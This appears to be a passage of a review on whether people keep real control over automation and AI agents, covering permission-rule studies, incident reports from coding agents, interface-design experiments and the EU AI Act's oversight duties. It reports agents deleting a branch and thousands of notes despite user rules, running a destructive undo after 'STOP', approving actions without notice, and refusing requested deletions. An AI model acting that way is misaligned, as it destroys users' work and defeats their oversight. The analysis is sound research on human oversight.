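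Some of these approvals were probably sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome that call. But 15 of 31 also let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, compared with 7 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

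Participants felt highly in control with all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. The rules group nevertheless stopped fewer unrequested actions than the other groups.

A rule can also permit more than its wording suggests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules named a programming language such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, but the rule may sound like permission to use one tool.

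Some permission settings did not do what their labels implied. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft email, without notifying the user. Users could not turn this off without removing the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, a related desktop agent, users could not revoke a session's access to a folder after granting it, and the access still applied if someone reopened the session later. These products may have changed since. The paper describes a wider pattern in which asking users for approval gives the appearance of control while automated decisions reduce the control they actually have.

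### Rules that did not apply as users expected

A developer using Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, wrote rules to stop it from running dangerous commands, including any that would delete a branch (a separate line of work on a project). The program listed 14 such rules as active. The agent then deleted a branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the problem and found that the program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for this kind of command. The developer could restore the branch only because another copy existed.

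*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs this incident and 29 others from public problem reports about Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The user understood a control correctly, but it did not work | 3 |
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it | 17 |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 |
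| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |

The first of the three broken controls was the unenforced list of 14 rules. The second was a filter meant to hide certain settings from Codex, but a saved copy later restored those settings. The third was a schedule limited to 17 runs, which started 116 by the user's count.

The 17 incidents with hidden scope are harder to attribute to a bug. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular reading tool. In auto mode, the agent used ordinary commands to read and edit files instead, so the rules never loaded. One edit corrupted a file, and the damage spread to the backups before the user noticed it days later. In another incident, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions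 for three days, while the program's own diagnostic reported no problem. This resembles pilots' mode errors, except that the interface had no label that could have alerted the user.

Hidden rules could also make an agent too strict. Some users had given Codex full access and told it never to ask for approval, yet it refused to delete files they had explicitly told it to delete. A hidden per-task setting overrode the visible one. Because Codex could not ask for approval, the users could not approve the deletion.

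A written instruction is weaker than a rule enforced by software, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to delete only old files and to show a list first. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. It may have misinterpreted the instruction, which was ambiguous and had no punctuation. The software also did not require confirmation.

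### Why the incident counts are not rates

The shares of broken rules (10%) and hidden scope (57%) among these incidents can't be generalised to all control failures. Yan used a program to rank 1,161 reports by signs of a serious action, an expectation of control and an attempt to recover, then analysed only those that documented the problem well enough to reconstruct it. The sample leaves out users who lost a file but didn't report it, and those who never realised that a rule had failed. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often rules worked, which people don't report as a problem. The 30 cases came from only 24 technical problems, because several incidents shared the same underlying fault.

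The way reports were selected also affects the findings on when users noticed problems. No report described a user noticing the problem before the agent acted, and 16 of the 30 users noticed only after damage had occurred. A report qualified only if an action or a change in the agent's controls had real consequences, so someone who spotted the problem in time and stopped the agent would usually have had nothing to report. The incidents show that these failures can happen and how they happen, in some cases with confirmation from the program's code. One researcher classified all the incidents, so the division into 3 and 17 depends on one person's judgment.

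### Stopping and resuming an agent

Users who do notice a problem usually try the nearest control, which may not do what they need. One person typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without first checking for any. A Codex user pressed "Continue" after a safety block, but the logs record 15 identical failures, making the button an accidental placebo control. Across the 30 incidents, users' attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six cases, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight.

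After an interruption, a user also has to find out what the agent has already done. Several people who resumed a task in Codex saw an old point in the conversation, although the later work was still on disk. The program had failed to read one number in its saved records because it contained a decimal point, and the displayed history stopped advancing. Users who trusted the screen risked telling the agent to repeat finished work. The developers fixed the fault in September 2026, but the fix did not repair histories that were already stuck, so users had to edit the saved files by hand.

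## Designs meant to correct false understanding and control

Codex users could not see work that was still saved on disk, so a screen that showed the saved state would have prevented their confusion. Many designers likewise try to show users more of the system. Others try to make users think before they accept advice, or make the advice easier to check. All these remedies require time, effort or money, and some have worked in one setting but failed in a closely related one.

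### Displays that include physical laws

An ordinary control panel shows each measurement separately, so operators have to remember how the measurements are related. Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological interface design* (1992) proposes a framework for displays that support people's reasoning about a process without making them think harder than the task requires. A later chapter, *Ecological Interface Design* (2000), argues that a display should show the constraints on the process, such as its goals and the laws of physics.

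At Three Mile Island, nothing on the panel indicated that the water was boiling. Water at 600°F stays liquid at 2,200 pounds per square inch but starts to boil when the pressure falls to about 1,540. An ecological display could plot pressure and temperature as a point on a chart with the boiling curve. Operators would see the point cross the curve without having to remember any figures.

Constraints can also reveal a fault that no sensor measures directly. Suppose the boiler with the heating app supplies 12 kilowatts, the house loses 6 kilowatts on a cold evening, and warming the house by 1°C takes 5 kilowatt-hours. Then:

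change in temperature per hour = (heat supplied − heat lost) / heat needed per degree

The house should warm by (12 − 6) / 5, or 1.2°C an hour, with the burner on, and cool at the same rate with the boiler locked out. If the app plotted the expected temperature beside the measured one, the two lines would be 2.4°C apart after an hour of lockout, even though the app has no flame sensor. An open window could produce a similar gap, but the owner would have reason to investigate in either case.

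Six crews of licensed nuclear operators tried ecological displays in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The crews understood what was happening better with ecological displays than with traditional ones, but only in situations that the plant's designers had not planned for and that procedures did not cover. Six crews is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because someone following a correct procedure has less need to work out the physics. The researchers recommended adding displays organised around the operators' tasks.

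The method is expensive because designers must model the whole process and the plant must have sensors for the quantities in the model. It also requires laws that the interface can display, such as the conservation of energy in a boiler. Users have no comparable law for working out what a social media feed or a language model should do next.

### Transparency for components and for whole procedures

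Designers can also show what the automation is doing and why, a principle called automation transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three nuclear simulator experiments with licensed crews. The first two covered the automation of individual components, including controllers and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action under certain conditions, for example by keeping a pump from starting while a valve is shut. An operator who sees only that the pump has not started can't tell whether it is broken or blocked. Displaying the blocking condition lets the operator tell which.

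Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in the first two experiments. These benefits did not appear in the third, in which the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity.

One possible reason is that an operator can understand a simple controller from its target and the current reading. Automation that works through a procedure chooses each step based on many conditions, so predicting it requires knowing its decision logic as well as its current step. But the third experiment may also have presented the information differently, so the result could be due to either the presentation or the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. AI agents are much more like the procedure automation than like an interlock, so the success with components is weak support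 for giving AI agents' users longer logs.

### Showing the reasons for advice

In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated "Recommender" advised them, and its advice was correct on 75% of missions. Each student completed half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one, which also showed the conditions the Recommender had used, such as rain, and how much each had changed its scores.

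With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations for students who also saw the Recommender's confidence and 0.70 for those who did not. Students with the fuller display also made correct decisions faster, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more, but they rejected wrong advice no more often. The fuller display therefore reduced underreliance but left overreliance about the same.

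The way errors appeared may help explain this. When the Recommender missed the rain, its graph lacked the rain symbol, and students could discover the error only by comparing the graph with a map. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator also had trouble noticing that a symbol had disappeared. On some missions, the error in the graph didn't matter because it was small and the Recommender still suggested the better vehicle.

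### Showing how confident the system is

About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each suggestion. They had learned that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. Students used this information, taking longer and rejecting more suggestions, both right and wrong, when the Recommender was only somewhat confident. But overall they did no better than students who never saw its confidence.

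An example of 100 missions shows how people can use accurate information and gain nothing. The two confidence levels were equally common, so the missions would divide roughly as follows.

| Recommender's confidence | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Effect of rejecting ten more at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (90%) | 45 | 5 | Avoids 1 error and causes 9 |
| Lower (60%) | 30 | 20 | Avoids 4 errors and causes 6 |

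If a suggestion is right with probability a, and there are only two options, then on average:

gain from one extra rejection = (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a

At 60% confidence the gain is −0.2, so a student who merely becomes more suspicious will make more mistakes. She benefits only if she checks the suggestions with low ratings. If she accepted all the high-confidence suggestions and judged the other 50 perfectly, she would be right on 95 missions, compared with 75 if she accepted everything. The students slowed down, but they became no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

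In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the paper on the Recommender discusses, confidence information did make pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it without checking gained an average of 0.5 correct decisions each time over following it. Some pilots reported doing this, but it also made them reject the low-confidence advice that was right.

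Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Alarms with several levels of certainty have improved decisions in experiments where participants also had a manual task, possibly because they had less time to check for themselves. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell when to rely on the answer. A product also needs accurate confidence figures, which the researchers in the vehicle experiment could build into their setup.

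### Making people think before they see advice

A display can contain everything users need and still fail if they habitually accept the system's advice without looking at the other information. "Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt that habit. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these designs in an experiment with 199 people. One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only on request.

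People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may do less for users most inclined to accept an answer and move on.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer can help a user notice the AI's errors. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user is right 70% of the time on her own, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 100 questions, the AI is wrong on 20. She disagrees with it on 14 of those, which gives her a reason to look again. She also disagrees with it on 24 of the 80 questions it gets right. In general, the share of the AI's errors that she disagrees with equals her own accuracy. If she is only guessing, she disagrees with half of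 the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so she learns nothing from the disagreement.

Even if she is right 70% of the time, she should not simply overrule the AI, because it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. The remedy works best for someone who knows something about the subject and can investigate when the answers differ. It works poorly for someone who asks a chatbot because she has no idea of the answer, and it delays her on every question, including the many that the chatbot gets right.

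The poor ratings are a practical problem because a company may not want to sell an assistant that people dislike, and users who can turn off the delay probably will. In most of the experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the advice, which is a form of the same remedy. People may therefore rely on wrong advice more in ordinary use than they did in those experiments.

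### An interface for checking sources

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface to help researchers check a language model's answers about scientific papers. It breaks an answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. Users can then see which of the answer's claims have no support and which points from the papers it leaves out. Showing omissions is unusual, since readers find missing steps particularly hard to notice.

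In the trial, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source links for another. Each task was to improve a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration.

| Average | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
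| Confidence in their own edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, and usability also fell significantly. The differences in confidence and in reliance, meaning how much of the model's text people left in place, were small enough to be due to chance.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

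reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The count ignored common words such as "the". For a draft with 150 other words, a participant who replaced 30 of them and deleted 15 would score 1 − 45/150, or 0.70.

This score is different from overreliance. A participant who changes nothing scores 1, whether they checked every claim and found the draft correct or never read it. Changing "increases" to "decreases" could fix a serious error but would barely change the score. The trial was also not precise enough to establish that reliance stayed the same, because the scores varied so widely that the results are compatible with a real drop of about 0.1.

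The participants also had little reason to put effort into checking. They were unpaid volunteers who were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the system was slow. One person did not believe everything the AI produced but considered it "close enough to complete the task at hand." Another found the interface cluttered on a small laptop screen. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, for reasons such as rushing, writing gibberish or being put off by delays, though everyday users would include people like these.

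Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people also need feedback on whether their corrections were right. Without it, users who have become suspicious of a language model can't learn which suspicions to act on. A longer trial using drafts with known errors would show whether PaperTrail helps people find those errors, which would be more important than the fall in trust.

### Switches and buttons that move

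The light switch in a house with home automation may be in the "off" position while the light is on, because software turned the light on. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, propose physical controls that move to match the system. They describe three kinds of behaviour:

- A control can change its own position. The light switch flips when the software turns on the light, and a "connect" button stays down until the connection succeeds.
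- A control can resist or disappear. A button that connects a generator to the power grid gets easier to press as the two come into step, and the button for a convertible's roof retracts when the car is in gear.
- A control can draw attention to itself. In a chemical plant close to its safety limits, a cover opens over the emergency stop button.

The designs have not been tested with users. Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes, including a button that can release itself and push back against a finger, but they write that the hardware needs refining before anyone can tell whether it works. Some of the ideas are older. For example, sliders on audio mixing desks already move by themselves to show their current settings.

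A control whose position shows the current mode could help with mode errors such as Degani's on the motorway. If the cruise control's "set" button had stayed down while the system was ready to take over, he could have felt its position without looking away from the road, though only if he had thought to touch it.

The meaning of a control's position depends on the signal that moves it. A switch that flips when software sends the "on" command would show only that the command was sent, like the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, but more convincingly. Goedicke's "connect" button avoids this if it releases only when the connection exists. Controls that resist or hide also let the system determine when the user can intervene, though Goedicke and colleagues suggest that users could sometimes override the resistance by pressing harder. Motors and moving parts cost more than an on-screen button,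 and a two-position switch cannot show the reasons for a decision.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require "high-risk" AI systems to support human supervision. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III), and systems that are, or help to ensure the safety of, certain regulated products (Annex I). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An app that schedules a boiler for comfort would probably not count as high-risk.

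*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Much of this information can be in a manual, so a provider could state a system's error rate correctly there while the person at the screen sees only a confidently worded recommendation.

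According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one.

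Neither article applies yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in these two articles to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates and lists only one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

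### Awareness of automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that providers will try to meet the duty on automation bias by adding a sentence to the manual or a warning to the screen. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning should count only if it works. Skitka's flight simulations support their concern, since neither a reminder to verify nor a lesson on the aid's typical errors solved the problem of automation bias.

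The article also gives the duty to the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review in a day and how much training they get. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to competent people and support them but does not mention automation bias.

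Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision does not show that the person relied too much on the system, and sometimes nobody can establish which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats any group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of unfairness. Suppose the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A supervisor who approves the list may have deferred to the system or reasonably concluded that the numbers are too small to show unfairness.

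Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the work. Records of how long each decision took would help. If a supervisor approved 200 complicated cases in ten minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each, which is reason to doubt that she reviewed them even without direct evidence of what she was thinking.

A strict duty could also lead providers who fear liability for overreliance to make supervisors so suspicious that they reject correct answers too. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences. A regulator who assumed that more suspicion is always better would see PaperTrail's lower trust scores as an improvement, although nobody knows whether its users caught more errors.

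### Whether a feeling of control is enough

Each of Article 14's requirements has a counterpart in an interface that gives people the feeling of an ability without the ability itself.

| What the person must be able to do | How an interface could provide only the feeling |
|---|---|
| Understand the system and monitor it for faults | A status light follows the command instead of the result |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A permanent warning becomes part of the background |
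| Interpret the output | An explanation seems clear but does not help her predict the system |
| Override a decision | An approval screen omits the effects of the action |
| Stop the system safely | A button reacts to her finger, but the system keeps running |

Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". A placebo button would not comply, even if users liked having it, and neither would a button that halted the system halfway through a dangerous operation.

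An override that works but is rarely used is a harder case. The article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an override is of little use to someone who can't tell which decisions to override. A provider could argue, with some support from the wording, that the article asks only for people to be "enabled" to override the system, and that whether they do so is up to them. No interface can guarantee that a tired supervisor will pay attention, but presentation can make a large difference. In Hossain's experiment with approval screens, people could refuse any request in every version, yet they refused far more of the unsafe ones when the display emphasised the consequences than when it gave only a short description.

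Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, which makes effectiveness the standard, is therefore more persuasive. The philosophical idea of "meaningful human control", which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons, supports it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) write that people need the authority to operate a system, but must also understand its decisions, be able to intervene, and make choices that actually shape the outcome. They acknowledge that the idea has no generally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law, so it can inform but not settle how Article 14 should be read.

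If effectiveness is the standard, supervisors' reports that they feel in control are poor evidence of compliance. In Yan's study of permission rules, people felt about equally in control with designs that protected them to different degrees. A provider could learn more by planting known errors among ordinary cases and recording how many errors supervisors catch, how many correct decisions they overturn, and whether the system does what they tell it. The deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff and workload, because a supervisor who catches most errors among 20 cases a day may catch a much smaller share among 200.
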